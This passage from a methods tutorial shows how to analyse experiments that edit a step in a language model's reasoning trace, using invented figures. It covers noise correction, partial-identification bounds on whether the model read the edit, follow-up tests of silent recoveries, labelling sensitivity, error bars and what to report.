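The average is over the two conditions, and δ is how much the edit changes the probability of a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in 50% of runs without the edit and 70% with it. Two unedited runs differ in correctness half the time. An edited run and an unedited run also differ half the time, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other gives zero, although the edit raised the error rate by 20 percentage points.

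The noise rate has to be measured with the same model and settings as the test. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran six models on unchanged medical cases, pairs of runs disagreed in 2.5% to 23.7% of comparisons, depending on the model. The correction can also be much larger than 4 points. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026) tests answers to questions about videos. Destroying the visual content changed the answer in 63.9% of replays, but the answer also changed in 34.6% of replays with the content intact, which leaves 29.3 points attributable to the edit.

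The experimenter can check the 340 by counting how many answers are the ones the errors imply. Suppose 325 of the 380 are, and the unedited reruns never produce those answers. Noise can explain few of the 325, so they count as propagation. The other 55 are a mixture of noise, failed corrections and answers that the edit disturbed in some other way.

### Bounds on how often the model read the edit

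The experimenter next reads the 620 continuations that kept the correct answer. In 250 of them, the model explicitly corrects the edited step. In the other 370, it reaches the correct answer without mentioning the error.

| Outcome | Traces | Did the model read the edited text? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, attributable to the edit | 340 | Yes |
| Changed answer, attributable to noise | 40 | Unknown |
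| Open correction | 250 | Yes |
| Silent recovery | 370 | Unknown |

At least 59% of the traces therefore show that the model read the edited text:

(340 + 250) / 1,000 = 59%

If every silent recovery was a silent repair, the figure is

(340 + 250 + 370) / 1,000 = 96%

The 96% figure excludes the 40 changes attributed to noise. The model may have read the edit in those cases too, so the strict maximum is 100%.

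The figure could be near 96%, since Yuan and colleagues found signs of error in hidden states that didn't appear in the written reasoning, but their result can't narrow the range.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified when the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range, which would still be 59% to 96% with 100,000 traces in the same proportions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that many scientists prefer to report a single estimate, even when it rests on fragile assumptions. Choosing a single number here would mean guessing how many of the 370 silent recoveries were repairs.

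### Following up the silent recoveries

For each of the 370 cases, the experimenter changes the rest of the trace to agree with the error, as in "3 × 12 = 38; 38 − 5 = 33", removes any line that contains the final answer, and asks the model to answer immediately. The model now gives a wrong answer in 210 cases and the right answer in 160.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) proposed the three-part protocol for corruption tests because models often copy the line that announces the answer. Without that line, the model can still copy 33 from the subtraction, so the follow-up tests the whole altered passage rather than the multiplication alone.

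The 210 wrong answers show that the model's answer can depend on the trace even in cases where it had recovered silently, but they don't show that the earlier recoveries were silent repairs. The model may have bypassed the 38 in the original test by working out 3 × 12 from the question, and then taken the 33 from the last line in the follow-up. That case would count among the 210 even though the original recovery was a bypass.

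The experimenter can't add the 210 to the earlier 590 and report that the model read the edit in 80% of traces, because the original test estimates a total effect and the follow-up estimates a fixed-trace effect.

The follow-up also needs its own control, because the 4% came from free continuations. Suppose the model receives the same 370 traces, complete and unedited but without the answer line, and gives 10 wrong answers. The altered text then accounts for about 200 of the 210 wrong answers in the follow-up.

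The 370 traces are also a selected group, which probably includes some lucky recoveries. Running the follow-up on all 1,000 traces would avoid this selection and give a fixed-trace effect to compare with the total effect of 34%.

For the 160 that stayed right, the experimenter measures question-only accuracy over several attempts. Suppose the model is usually right on 130 of them and usually wrong on the other 30. The model doesn't need the trace for the 130, so bypass is plausible there, although the model may still have read the error and repaired it.

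On the other 30 questions, the model gave the right answer even though it can't reliably answer them alone and every step after the edit supported the wrong answer. It probably used something in the trace, such as the correct steps before the edit. It could then have repaired the error silently, or recalculated the result from those steps without using the edited number.

### Reading the edit and needing the step

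Even a reliable figure of 59% would not mean that the model needs 59% of the original steps. A model that openly corrects "3 × 12 = 38", or even carries the error forward, has read the line, but it might still have answered 31 if the line had never been there.

Jia and Mu similarly distinguish whether a model needs its trace from whether the trace constrains what the model writes next. To test need, the experimenter could delete the step, keep its content out of the later text, and ask for an immediate answer. If the answer changed in only 15% of traces, the model could still have read the edited step in at least 59%.

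The 59% is also not a lower bound on L, the share of answers that would follow the edit if the model repaired nothing. An open correction shows that the model noticed the error, but not what it would have answered without the correction. The original test alone shows that L is at least about 34%.

### How labels and sample size move the result

Suppose a second reader decides that 100 of the 250 open corrections never state that anything was wrong. In these, the model just writes the right number after the wrong one. Moving them to silent recovery lowers the bound to

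(340 + 150) / 1,000 = 49%

The upper figure stays at 96% because the relabelled traces might still be silent repairs. The experimenter would also have 470 silent recoveries to follow up instead of 370.

A shift of this size is realistic. If annotators moved the same share of the 250 as they did of Jia and Mu's self-corrections, the lower bound would fall to about 41%, though that is probably too pessimistic.

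Labelling errors also may not cancel out. For hints based on someone's stated opinion, Young found 883 traces that only the more lenient method counted as acknowledging the hint, and 2 that only the stricter method counted.

Sampling error matters less in this example. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas for a proportion p measured on n independent questions:

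standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

For the silent recoveries, p is 0.37 and n is 1,000, so the standard error is 0.0153 and the interval runs from 34.0% to 40.0%. Yee and colleagues chose 300 traces per dataset after a power analysis, partly to limit labelling by hand. With 300 traces, the interval would run from 31.5% to 42.5%.

The lower bound of 59% is the share of edited traces in which the model did something other than recover silently (63%), minus the 4% measured in the reruns. Because the bound combines two measured rates, its interval is slightly wider than that of a simple proportion. Treating the rates as independent gives an interval of 55.8% to 62.2%. The disagreement over 100 labels moves the bound by about three times this 3.2-point margin.

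The formula also assumes that each trace comes from a different question. If the experimenter had made four edits for each of 250 questions, and all four always had the same outcome, the 1,000 traces would carry only as much information as 250. The interval for silent recovery would be twice as wide, from 31.0% to 43.0%. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

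Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce the noise, unless the lower temperature is the one being studied, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge an editing test:

- The effect it estimates, total or fixed-trace, and whether the model continued freely or had to answer at once.
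- The type, size and position of the edit, and how the experimenter checked that the error would change the answer.
- The traces excluded and why, with the model's original accuracy. This includes the treatment of missing answers. Pan and Pan counted them as failures in their main analysis, and leaving them out reduced the selection gap for all four models that made mistakes.
- The controls and their results, including unedited reruns, placebo edits and question-only accuracy.
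- The labelling procedure, with the full prompt for any language model that assigned labels, a comparison with human labels, and the results under a stricter definition.
- The rate of every outcome, with the number of questions and an interval. Propagation should be separate from other wrong answers, and open correction from silent recovery.
- The claim that these results support. For the invented data, it could read: "The model read the edited step in at least 59% of traces, or 49% under stricter labels. We don't know how many of the silent recoveries were repairs."
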